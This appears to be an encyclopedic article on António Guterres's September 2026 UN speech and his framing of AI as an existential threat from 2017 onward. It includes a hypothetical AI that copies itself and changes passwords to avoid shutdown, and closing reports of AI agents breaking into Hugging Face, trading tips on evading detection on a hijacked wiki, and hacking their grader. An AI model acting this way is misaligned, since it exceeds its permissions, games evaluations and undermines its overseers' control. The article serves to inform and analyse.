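# AI as an existential threat in António Guterres's September 2026 General Assembly speech

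## The Secretary-General, the General Assembly and the term "existential threat"

António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), gave his last address to the annual gathering of world leaders at the UN General Assembly in New York on 22 September 2026, and used part of it to call for common safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI). Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, leaves office on 31 December after ten years. He has long pushed for global governance of AI, according to Geo News' *UN chief calls for AI curbs, end to wars* (2026). Six days before the address, he told reporters that the world faced "three existential threats", which Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) lists as runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. He spoke during a public dispute over whether to slow AI development.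 AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had just proposed that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had also said development needed to slow. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced himself from them, and US President Donald Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a hoax".

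### What a Secretary-General can and cannot do

Five articles of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, define the office of Secretary-General. They make the Secretary-General the organisation's "chief administrative officer", require him to report to the General Assembly each year on its work, and forbid him to take instructions from any government. Article 99 adds the political power to bring to the Security Council any matter that in his opinion may threaten international peace and security. None of the five articles gives him the power to make rules for states or companies.

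In *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems*, an Associated Press interview, Guterres told Lederer (2026) that his two powers are to raise his voice about the world's problems and to call governments together. He has no army, no intelligence service and not much money. He can also mediate quietly as part of his "good offices", the UN's term for the public and private steps a Secretary-General takes to try to stop disputes from arising or spreading. Mediation depends on the parties wanting a mediator, and Guterres said the UN had "no leverage" on Ukraine and the Middle East.

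The office also depends on the states it is supposed to criticise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the Role of the UN Secretary-General?* reports that in 2016 Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, removed a Saudi-led military coalition from a list of groups that had exploited children, after threats to humanitarian funding. The United States has historically been the UN's largest funder, and Lederer reports that it has failed to pay billions of dollars to the regular and peacekeeping budgets. It is also home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A Secretary-General who wants American companies to accept outside oversight is therefore asking for help from a government that can withhold UN funding.

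The Secretary-General's power to convene meetings on AI is limited. In the week before the speech, a reporter asked Guterres whether the coming gathering would be the perfect moment for an AI summit. He answered that there was no time to prepare one properly, though he thought a serious summit with governments, companies, scientists and civil society would make sense "at the right moment". Persuasion has worked better, though slowly, and AsiaOne notes that the Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI in 2025 at his urging. He has no power over companies beyond appealing to them. In June 2026 he called on every major AI company to publish the carbon, water and land footprint of its systems. Two weeks later he said in Geneva that a few had taken first steps, according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, the UN's text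 of his remarks.

### The Assembly, the Council and the general debate

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly approves the UN's budget and can create panels and forums, but its resolutions on most policy questions are recommendations that governments may legally ignore. It cannot even expel a member that persistently violates the UN Charter without a recommendation from the Security Council (Article 6).

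The Security Council has only fifteen members but much more formal power than the General Assembly. It has the main responsibility for international peace and security, and its decisions can bind every member state. Five members (the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom) hold permanent seats, and any one of them can veto a decision. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes the writers Richard Falk and Hans von Sponeck, who say the Security Council has "almost unlimited potential authority" when the five agree but is "generally paralyzed" when they don't.

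The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, can each veto any binding Council decision on it. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes a Council debate on 24 September 2025, a year before the speech, at which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, said that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. States could instead write a treaty without the Council's permission. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and each would normally have to pass or apply its own laws before the treaty changed what a company does.

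The speech was not part of either kind of lawmaking. Each September, heads of state and government travel to New York to present their priorities to the Assembly during what Global Issues' *UN’s Guterres to world leaders* (2025) calls high-level week. At the main event, the general debate, leaders read prepared speeches one after another for several days, and no vote follows. The Secretary-General speaks before them. In 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly begins general debate* (2026), Guterres gave his "state-of-the-world" report right before the debate formally opened, and Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, the president of the Assembly's 81st session, then presided over it.

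Nearly 130 leaders came to New York. Geo News reports that Chinese President Xi Jinping and the leaders of India, Germany and South Africa did not, so the head of one of the two leading AI powers was absent. Two weeks earlier, at the opening of the session, Rahman had said that the member states "ultimately hold decision-making responsibility" and that the Secretary-General and his staff have the job of giving them concrete options, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript.

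### Existential risk and existential threat

Researchers use the word "existential" in a narrow sense. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out early or permanently loses most of what it could have become. Besides extinction, he counted three other cases: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it in good shape and later ruins itself. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential risk more briefly as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His cases are extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia.

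Both definitions require the damage to be permanent. Even a war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe in this sense if the survivors could rebuild. Neither definition depends on likelihood, so a risk can be existential and very improbable, and calling a danger existential does not estimate its probability.

Diplomats use "existential threat" more broadly than researchers do. In his opening speech on 8 September, Rahman called sea level rise "an existential matter" for small island states and low-lying coastal nations, which is a reasonable description for countries that may end up under water. Bostrom's paper has a grid that sorts risks by severity, from barely noticeable to crushing, and by scope, from a single person to all future generations. On that grid, the loss of an island state is crushing for its people but local in scope. An existential risk in Bostrom's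 sense must be crushing and affect all, or nearly all, future generations.

Guterres's list of 16 September stretches the word further, since it puts inequality beside AI and climate change. Inequality does not threaten anyone's survival directly, as a rising sea does. Guterres described an indirect link to Lederer the next day, saying that escalating inequality is becoming a serious driver of instability and conflict. In this diplomatic sense, an "existential threat" is a danger to the survival of a people, a state or humanity, and speakers often apply the term to whatever they think could bring such a danger about. The term is used to set priorities for governments and does not specify who would perish, how, or with what probability, so the list is not a finding that AI, climate change and inequality are equally likely to end human history.

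The two senses are closer for AI than for any other item on the list. Bostrom and Ord both treat advanced AI as a possible cause of existential catastrophe in the strict sense, and Guterres feared "a gigantic disaster at global level" from a race to the bottom on AI safety. Even there he did not mention extinction, and a gigantic disaster need not be permanent.

Reporters have also mixed Guterres's words with their own. ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026), an Associated Press report on the address of 22 September, opens with "the existential threats" of climate, runaway AI and inequality, but that phrase is the reporter's summary. The report quotes Guterres on AI as saying "shared existential risks", in a passage about Cold War rivals. He had used "existential threats" at the press conference, and nothing suggests that he chose between the two terms with the philosophers'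 distinction in mind.

### Runaway AI and loss of control

Speakers at the UN used the word "runaway" about AI before Guterres listed runaway AI as one of his three threats. According to Geo News, China said at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, that the technology should not become a "runaway horse". Guterres told the Geneva meeting in July 2026 that AI was advancing at "runaway speed", explaining that people were deploying it faster than anyone, including its builders, could keep up with. In September he said that development was racing ahead of the understanding of its risks. He uses "runaway AI" to mean AI whose development or behaviour outpaces human understanding and control, and he seldom separates concern about the industry's pace from concern about how the machines behave.

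Loss of control is the narrower idea and applies only to AI. It means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

Suppose a company gives an AI system the job of keeping its online service running, along with the passwords to its servers. When the engineers decide to switch the system off for repairs, it copies itself to computers elsewhere and changes the passwords, because a shutdown would interrupt the service. If the engineers can still find and delete the copies, this is a serious malfunction, but if they can't and the copies go on working against them, they have lost control.

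Now suppose instead that the system does everything the engineers ask, but the company releases a stronger version every month, before its testers have finished with the last one. Nobody has lost control yet, but Guterres's phrase would cover this case too. The first case calls for technical work on keeping systems correctable, while this one calls for slowing releases or speeding up the tests. The two are connected, since a company that doesn't finish its tests is less likely to learn that a system resists being switched off.

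### The UN's bodies on AI

The UN had already set up several AI initiatives when Guterres asked for cooperation in September 2026. The oldest was the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which he created in 2023. Its 39 members included technology executives, government officials and academics from countries such as the United States, Russia and Japan. Guterres sums up its message as a call for the world to govern AI together. Its final report in 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among states.

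The Global Digital Compact turned that advice into a commitment. The UN's member states adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement on international cooperation, and committed to creating the two bodies. The Compact is not a treaty, so a government that neglects it faces no legal penalty. But Guterres treats the Compact and the Pact together as his mandate, which is useful to him because he can't legislate.

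The first of the new bodies is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in 2025. Its 40 experts come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres said its purpose was to help close the "AI knowledge gap" and assess the technology's real effects on economies and societies. The Panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. It can assess evidence but has no authority to inspect a laboratory, demand a company's test results or hold back a product.

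Its companion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for all 193 member states. The Assembly gave it the task of hosting open discussions. Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the subjects, which include safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source development and the gap between countries that have the technology and those that lack it. The Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, which is little time for so many governments, and nothing they say there is binding. It launched in New York in September 2025 and held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026. The next is due in New York in 2027. Guterres told the Geneva session that the Dialogue deals with civilian AI, which leaves lethal autonomous weapons, which he calls "killer robots" in his speeches, to other negotiations.

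Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Panel gives them all the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also asked states to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with credible and independent oversight. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has a mandate to provide that oversight, so governments would have to create it. It would reach the companies that build the most advanced systems only if the American and Chinese governments took part.

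## How Guterres spoke about AI from 2017 to July 2026

Guterres began speaking about AI in 2017, his first year in office, but did not himself call it an existential threat until January 2024. In June 2023 he had reported that AI developers called it one. By January 2025 he had named AI alongside climate change as an existential threat in three major speeches. He then stopped using the word, even when he warned about AI at the General Assembly in September 2025 and January 2026, and in Geneva in July 2026.

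### Jobs, cyberattacks and a divided world

In June 2017, Guterres said in *The Secretary-General's video message to the Artificial Intelligence for Global Good Summit* that AI interested him as someone with a background in engineering. He had concerns about cybersecurity, human rights, privacy and jobs, and he thought developing countries were the most likely to fall behind. He offered the UN as "a universal platform for discussion" but did not ask for rules. He was already concerned about the pace of AI, which he said was advancing at "warp speed", a phrase he used again in 2023.

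In September 2017 Guterres built his first address to the Assembly's annual gathering of leaders around seven "threats and tests". The nuclear peril came first, then terrorism, unresolved conflicts, climate change and inequality. AI came under the sixth heading, "the dark side of innovation", along with cyber war, the dark web and genetic engineering. (The seventh was migration, which he said he did not regard as a threat.) In the English text, *We are a World in Pieces* (Guterres, 2017), he calls AI a "game changer" that could transform lives but might also have a dramatic impact on labour markets, global security and "the very fabric of societies". He said that new technologies could do "incalculable damage" unless people handled them responsibly, that governments were not prepared, and that traditional forms of regulation did not apply. He again proposed a forum where states, companies,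 academics and civil society could discuss the way forward.

Guterres delivered the AI passage in French. In the UN's transcript of the speech as he gave it, *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly* (Guterres, 2017), the second danger is to "la société mondiale", global society, where the English text has global security. *Société* and *sécurité* are easy to confuse, in speech or in typing. He used the English version when he quoted the passage to the Geneva meeting in July 2026, so he probably meant security from the start. He also told the meeting that only two other leaders had mentioned AI in 2017.

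A year later, Guterres gave technology more prominence. In *Address to the General Assembly*, Guterres (2018) singled out "two epochal challenges", climate change and the new risks that come with advances in technology, a pairing he would return to for years. Of the two, he called only climate change a "direct existential threat". He said technology brought "risks and serious dangers". Earlier in the speech he had mentioned "massive, existential threats to people and planet" without listing them, and a generous reader could count technology among them. He also warned of "runaway climate change", and later used "runaway" to describe AI.

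Much of the technology passage was about work. He expected traditional jobs to change or disappear while the number of young job-seekers grew, and he thought retraining would be needed on a scale nobody had imagined. He thought governments might need stronger safety nets and eventually a universal basic income. He cited estimates that cybercrime was earning $1.5 trillion a year, and he worried about disinformation and about news feeds that reinforce people's belief that their side is right. He treated AI as one technology among several, except in warfare, where he named its weaponisation as a growing concern in its own right.

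Guterres (2019), in *Address to the 74th Session of the UN General Assembly*, described a possible "Great Fracture", in which the two largest economies split the world in two. Each half would have its own dominant currency, trade and financial rules, internet and AI capacities, and zero-sum military strategy. He said the risk might not yet be large, but was real. He presented AI as one part of the split, not its cause, and his proposed remedies were not specific to AI. They were a universal economy, respect for international law and strong multilateral institutions.

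He repeated the warning in September 2020, again naming AI capacities, and said that "we must do everything to avoid a new Cold War", the Philippine news site Rappler reported. CADE's *UN Secretary-General addresses the 'dark side of the digital world'* describes another Assembly speech, about "four horsemen" that threaten the global future, in which AI was again part of a wider complaint about digital technology, alongside lost jobs, cybercrime, terrorists online and fake news. Of his ideas from these years, the fear of a split lasted. A world with two rival AI systems and two sets of rules would have trouble agreeing on any common limits, so this fear and his later fear of uncontrolled AI both lead to the request that the United States and China work within one system.

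### The nuclear-war comparison of June 2023

Generative AI, which produces text, images and video on request, changed how Guterres talked about AI. On 12 June 2023 he presented reporters with a UN policy brief about lies and hatred on digital platforms, but he opened with AI. He said the alarm bells were deafening, and loudest from the developers who had designed it. In *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, Guterres (2023) said these scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war", and added, "We must take those warnings seriously."

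Guterres therefore presented the comparison with nuclear war as the developers' and endorsed taking it seriously, without saying that he agreed. The press did not always make this distinction. *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023) opened by reporting the warning as Guterres's own, and quoted the sentence about the scientists only further down. Readers who stopped at the headline would have thought the judgement was his.

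He may also have made the warning stronger than it was. He did not name its source, but Massoud connected his remarks with a statement that hundreds of AI scientists and executives had signed shortly before. They agreed that lowering the chance of human extinction from AI should be a priority worldwide, along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Listing dangers together as priorities doesn't mean that they are equally large, so "on a par" goes somewhat further than the signatories did. "Existential threat" is also looser than "extinction".

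He soon turned to present harms, telling the reporters that generative AI "must not distract us from the damage digital technology is already doing". He followed this with four sentences ending in the word "now", about hatred and lies that were fuelling conflict, threatening democracy and undermining public health. His main proposal was a code of conduct for online platforms, which he hoped governments and companies would follow voluntarily. For AI, he pointed to agreements still under preparation, including the Global Digital Compact and an accord on the global governance of AI. Within a few minutes he had acknowledged both the risk of extinction and present harms, though people who worry about one often accuse those who worry about the other of focusing on the wrong problem.

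Five weeks later, on 18 July, the United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023), he again attributed the strongest words to others, saying that AI's creators had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". But he went further in his own voice than he had in June. Without action on those risks, he said, "we are derelict in our responsibilities to present and future generations". He also argued that the UN Charter's concern for succeeding generations gives the organisation a mandate to deal with long-term global risks, and that "AI poses just such a risk".

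He warned that terrorists, criminals or governments could use AI to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction". He said AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping and humanitarian operations, and he found the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons, biotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics "deeply alarming". Most of these warnings were about people using AI to hurt others. He also mentioned accidents and malfunctioning systems, and said that AI's designers had no idea where their breakthrough might lead, but he gave these points only a few sentences. He had not yet made a theme of AI systems acting against the people in charge of them.

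### The proposal for an international AI agency

On the day of the June briefing, he also told reporters that he would be "favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments created the IAEA in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear technology and watch for possible violations. The Canadian outlet Global News quoted him calling such a model "very interesting" and adding that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations".

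In July Guterres presented a broader version of the idea to the Security Council. He welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The new body would help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks, and set up and run "internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". It would also gather expertise for governments that lacked it.

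The three bodies do very different work. The IAEA sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The civil aviation body sets standards that national authorities apply to airlines and airports. The climate panel reviews research and tells governments what scientists know, but has no power over carbon emitters. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA could find out what a company was doing, while one modeled on the climate panel could only report on published evidence. By naming all three, Guterres left open how much power he wanted the new body to have. This probably made the idea easier to welcome, but it also made it harder to act on.

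He also told the Council why governing AI would be difficult. Powerful models were already widely available to the public. Unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, AI tools could move around the world "leaving very little trace". Private companies also led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. All three points count against simply copying the nuclear inspectorate, so he was already aware of the main weakness of the approach he found interesting.

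At the General Assembly that September, he again called for an organisation akin to the IAEA. The Washington Times (2023) reported this as a key message of his opening remarks, in which he called AI "a subject of both awe and fear". In October he launched the High-Level Advisory Body, a step within his own power. At the launch he described the "surreal experience" of watching himself, through an AI app, deliver a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak (United Nations, *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

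His tone was cooler that day. "Without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", he said, it was already clear that malicious use of AI could undermine trust in institutions, weaken social cohesion and threaten democracy, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body on risks, opportunities, and international governance* (2023). His point was that governments had enough reason to act whether or not they believed the developers' warning, which he did not reject. This is a sensible way to recruit states that find talk of extinction far-fetched.

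He then mentioned the inspectorate less in his main speeches. In January 2024 he wanted a "networked and adaptive" governance model, and from that September he promoted the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Of his three models, governments have come closest to building the one based on the climate panel.

### AI and climate change as two existential threats

The first major speech in which Guterres himself applied the word "existential" to AI was his address on 17 January 2024 to the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. In the text published by the UN's regional information centre, UNRIC's *Special Address to the World Economic Forum* (2024), he speaks of "serious, even existential threats" from "runaway climate chaos" and "the runaway development" of AI "without guard rails". He no longer attributed the judgement to developers, but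 he hedged it with "even" and applied it only to AI developed fast and without limits.

In Davos, Guterres complained mainly that governments seemed "powerless to act together" against both threats, because geopolitical divisions kept them from agreeing on global solutions. *At Davos Forum, Secretary-General Warns of Global Norms Collapsing* also records him saying that every new version of generative AI increased the risk of serious unintended consequences. He cited a warning from the International Monetary Fund that AI would very likely worsen inequality, and he accused some powerful technology companies of pursuing profit with "a clear disregard for human rights, personal privacy, and social impact". None of these is a danger to humanity's survival, unless he meant much more by "unintended consequences" than he explained.

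In 2024, Guterres wanted governments to work urgently with technology companies on "risk management frameworks for current AI development", and on monitoring and reducing future harms. He was therefore already asking for a framework to manage AI risk more than two years before his September 2026 speech. But he described it as work between governments and companies and did not mention independent oversight.

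By September 2024 he had stopped hedging. He told the General Assembly that impunity, inequality and uncertainty made the state of the world unsustainable, and that "two existential threats" made the uncertainty worse. In the official text, the United Nations' *Address to the General Assembly* (2024), the two threats are the climate crisis and the rapid advance of technology, "in particular" AI. A few minutes later he called new technologies "another unpredictable existential risk", using "threat" and "risk" interchangeably.

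His fears about AI on that occasion were mostly political. He said a few companies and even individuals had gained enormous power over the technology "with little accountability or oversight". He warned that without a global approach to managing it, the Great Fracture would follow, with two internets, two markets and two economies, and every country would have to pick a side. He asked whether AI would lead to more freedom or more conflict, but did not answer. He saw the UN as the solution because he thought it was the only place where all countries could debate AI: "The global debate happens here, or it does not happen." He named two Assembly resolutions, along with the Global Digital Compact and the advice of his High-Level Body, as foundations to build on.

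Guterres presented his priorities for the year to the General Assembly on 15 January 2025 (Kuwait Times, *Humanity has opened Pandora's box of ills*, 2025). He said that four ills had escaped from a modern Pandora's box and could, at worst, "upend our very existence". He listed them as "runaway conflicts", widespread inequality, climate change and "out-of-control technology" (Guterres, *UN Secretary-General António Guterres's Address On 2025 Priorities*, 2025). Three of the four return in the list of existential threats he gave reporters in September 2026. The adjectives seem interchangeable, since he applied "runaway" to conflicts and "out-of-control" to technology, which is a reason not to read a technical meaning into his later phrase "runaway AI".

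The examples Guterres gave when he came to AI governance were algorithmic bias and data privacy, although "out-of-control technology" sounds like a fear of machines that people can no longer stop. He urged the Assembly to establish the Scientific Panel "without delay", to start the Global Dialogue that same year and to help developing countries use AI. He also said that "humanity's hand must be firmly in control of technology", but did not describe how people might lose that control.

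He went furthest a week later, on 22 January, when he returned to Davos. Guterres (2025), in *Davos 2025*, recalled the decades people had spent under the shadow of nuclear annihilation. He said that threat remained, but "when it comes to existential threats, nuclear is no longer alone". The climate crisis and "the ungoverned expansion of artificial intelligence", he said, now threatened to "upend life as we know it". In June 2023 he had only relayed a comparison between AI and nuclear war. Now he made his own, which was more careful than "on a par" because it placed AI in the same class as nuclear weapons without claiming that the dangers were equal.

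As before, he specified "ungoverned" AI each time he called it a threat, and the UN's own news summary, United Nations (2025), listed the second danger as "unregulated" AI. He said AI held "untold promise" for learning, medicine, farming and clearing landmines. Left ungoverned, it could deceive people, disrupt economies and labour markets, undermine trust in institutions, have "chilling effects on the battlefield" and deepen inequality. He presented the Global Digital Compact as his answer to these risks.

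This list does not seem to support the label. Disrupted labour markets and lost trust can do great damage, but societies can recover from them, whereas researchers use "existential catastrophe" to mean one that allows no recovery. His 2023 speech to the Security Council described dangers that fit the label better, such as AI combined with nuclear weapons or biotechnology, but there he attributed the word "existential" to AI's creators. By using it himself in Davos, he signalled to business and political leaders that AI belonged near the top of their agenda, but he did not separately argue that AI could end or permanently cripple humanity.

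### Human control over weapons

Guterres's position has changed least on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2018 he told the Assembly that weapons able to select and attack targets on their own could start new arms races and weaken efforts to contain threats. He called the prospect of machines with the power to take human life "morally repugnant". He said he was encouraged by ten possible guiding principles that a group of government experts had drawn up in Geneva the month before, but he did not ask for a ban in that address.

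In July 2023, Guterres told the Security Council that he agreed with the many experts who recommended prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons without human control. In his forthcoming policy brief on peace, he would call on states to conclude negotiations by 2026 on a legally binding instrument. It would prohibit only weapons that operate without human control or oversight and that also could not comply with international humanitarian law. A government that believed its autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war might therefore argue that they fell outside the ban. He also wanted states to agree never to withdraw human control from nuclear weapons.

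In December 2024, Guterres returned to the Security Council and said that nobody should ever leave humanity's fate to the "black box" of an algorithm, meaning a system whose reasoning people cannot inspect. UN Geneva's *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* connects the phrase with human control over the use of force. He said that recent conflicts had become testing grounds for military AI, and he called the possible integration of AI with nuclear weapons particularly alarming. He believed that no country should rely on AI to select or engage targets autonomously.

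Progress towards a treaty was slow. States had discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in May 2025 they held two days of informal talks in New York. Guterres told that meeting that the weapons were "politically unacceptable" and morally repugnant, and that time was running out. UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* also quotes Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of about 270 organisations. She saw growing agreement on a two-tier approach, under which a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. But governments had not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, and it was unclear what a law requiring "meaningful human control" would look like. "We are not yet negotiating," she said, though the Secretary-General's deadline was at most a year and a half away.

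He repeated the deadline at the Security Council on 24 September 2025, asking for a binding instrument "by next year". The speech includes his best-known line on the subject, "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". Global Issues' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* places the line after remarks on AI-enabled targeting, cyberattacks and faked audio and video that could set off a diplomatic crisis. He then asked for human control over the use of force and insisted that decisions on nuclear weapons "must rest with humans – not machines". He was talking about governments handing their decisions to software, which they could still refuse to do, although out of context the line reads like a warning that AI might take over.

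In Geneva in July 2026, Guterres demanded a ban on autonomous weapons under international law and said states should not wait for an atrocity before acting. He did not mention the 2026 deadline. He also called the weapons his "main concern". L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) took this to mean that military AI worried him most. But he had just noted that AI models and chips had moved onto the battlefield, so he may have meant only his main concern about AI in war.

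### Speed, power and machines that decide

Guterres did not mention existential threats in his September 2025 address to the General Assembly (*Secretary-General's address to the Opening of the General Debate*). He said that AI was "rewriting human existence in real time", by which he meant that it was changing how people learn, work, communicate and decide what to trust. He put technology fourth among five choices facing the world, after peace, human rights and climate justice. He asked how to "steer it for the greater good" and did not want to halt AI.

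He did, however, warn that AI was outpacing "regulation and responsibility", that control of it was concentrated in a few hands, and that it was giving people tools for surveillance and social control on a huge scale, for disruption "and even mass destruction". These technologies, he said, remained "largely ungoverned". He called for universal guardrails and common standards. He said that no company should be above the law, no machine should decide who lives or dies, and nobody should deploy a system without transparency, safety and accountability. He welcomed the Assembly's decision a month earlier to establish the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

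He never explained why he had stopped using the word "existential". He may have thought it more useful to build on the two newly agreed bodies than to raise the alarm, but that is a guess. He also did not use the word for climate change in that address or in his next priorities speech, so the change may have had little to do with AI.

In that speech, *Secretary-General's remarks to the General Assembly*, on 15 January 2026, Guterres (2026) presented AI as an example of concentrated wealth and power. He said that the 500 richest people had added $2.2 trillion to their fortunes in a year, and that the wealthiest and their companies were "calling the shots like never before". He saw a corruption of institutions, as well as inequality, when a handful of people could sway elections or set the terms of public debate. He said that AI and the algorithms that shape people's lives were too important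 for a few companies to control, or to run only for attention and outrage, and asked how societies could protect children from "the tyranny of the algorithm". In this speech, the "clear and present danger" was the concentration of power, which threatened the Charter and equal rights. As remedies, he proposed guardrails, accountability, shared standards and help for countries without the technology.

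On 6 July 2026 Guterres opened the Global Dialogue in Geneva with his fullest treatment of AI up to then. He described AI as an experiment on "our own societies — without a plan and without consent". He did not say who was running the experiment, but he then said that a handful of companies and countries held the computing power, data and talent, and that most nations had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures. The complaint about consent is partly about democracy, because it would still apply to a perfectly safe AI system if a few firms had imposed it on everyone else.

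He organised the dangers as three warnings from science, about speed, power and truth. On speed, he said that the internet took fifteen years to reach a billion people and AI took two. He also made a new claim, that AI systems were "no longer tools awaiting instruction" and were writing code, acting online and making choices "with less and less human oversight". Institutions built to govern machines that follow commands, he said, "are not ready for machines that decide". His warnings about power and truth were familiar from earlier speeches. On truth, he said that a lie made with AI can now persuade as well as the truth, while people can dismiss real evidence as fake.

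In 2023 Guterres listed malfunctioning systems among many dangers, most of which were things people might do with AI. By mid-2026 his first warning included what AI systems did on their own. This was closer to what researchers mean by loss of control, but still milder. Falling oversight means that people are letting systems act unwatched, and they could choose to watch more closely. He did not say that AI systems were resisting correction.

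His proposals had also become more concrete. He wanted common baselines for the most advanced, or "frontier", systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge with three rules. Companies would have to prove, with independent oversight, that a system was safe for children before giving them access. They would have to stop their AI from generating sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove any such images. If a child was in distress, the system would have to stop and connect the child with human support. He said machines could inform decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, but a human must make those decisions and answer for them.

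He also asked for money. Private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and he called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. More than twenty states had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to share knowledge, and he would soon propose a Global Fund for AI to the Assembly. He added a reason for his earlier request that companies publish their environmental footprint, saying that data centres could use more electricity than all but five nations by 2030.

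Guterres answered the objection that rules hold back innovation by arguing that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments acted "to hold their makers to account". He had listed accountability as one of several remedies since 2023, and in Geneva he made it a condition of trusting AI.

Guterres did not use the word "existential" in the Geneva speech, but two of its sentences are about permanent loss and come closer to the researchers' definition than anything he said in Davos. He warned, "Some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed," without saying which lines he meant. He also told the delegates that theirs might be the last generation that could still "set the terms" for how people and machines live together.

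## The three existential threats named on 16 September 2026

At a press conference in New York on 16 September 2026, ten weeks after the Geneva speech, Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", returning to the word "existential" after he had stopped using it about AI. Global Issues reports that he spent nearly half his remarks on the technology. Much of what he said was a reply to the heads of several leading AI companies, who had just said that AI development should slow down.

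### Calls for a slowdown from inside the industry

Anthropic had raised the idea in June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the company wanted leading AI companies to find a coordinated way to pause development, because AI was improving so quickly that people might lose control of it. OpenAI argued for a different approach that week. Nolan (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had asked the US government to help build a slowdown plan. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counts over 1,300 signatories and describes a narrower request, for the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI, through international coordination.

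The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, researchers later found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode. In that episode, agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it as a message board to swap tips on evading restrictions and detection.

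In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Several Anthropic employees supported him, including the safety lead Evan Hubinger, who wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Hubinger put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%.

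### Amodei's plan for pacing AI development

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing course. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building the next generation of AI. He thought this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems if left unchecked.

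He also pointed to the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

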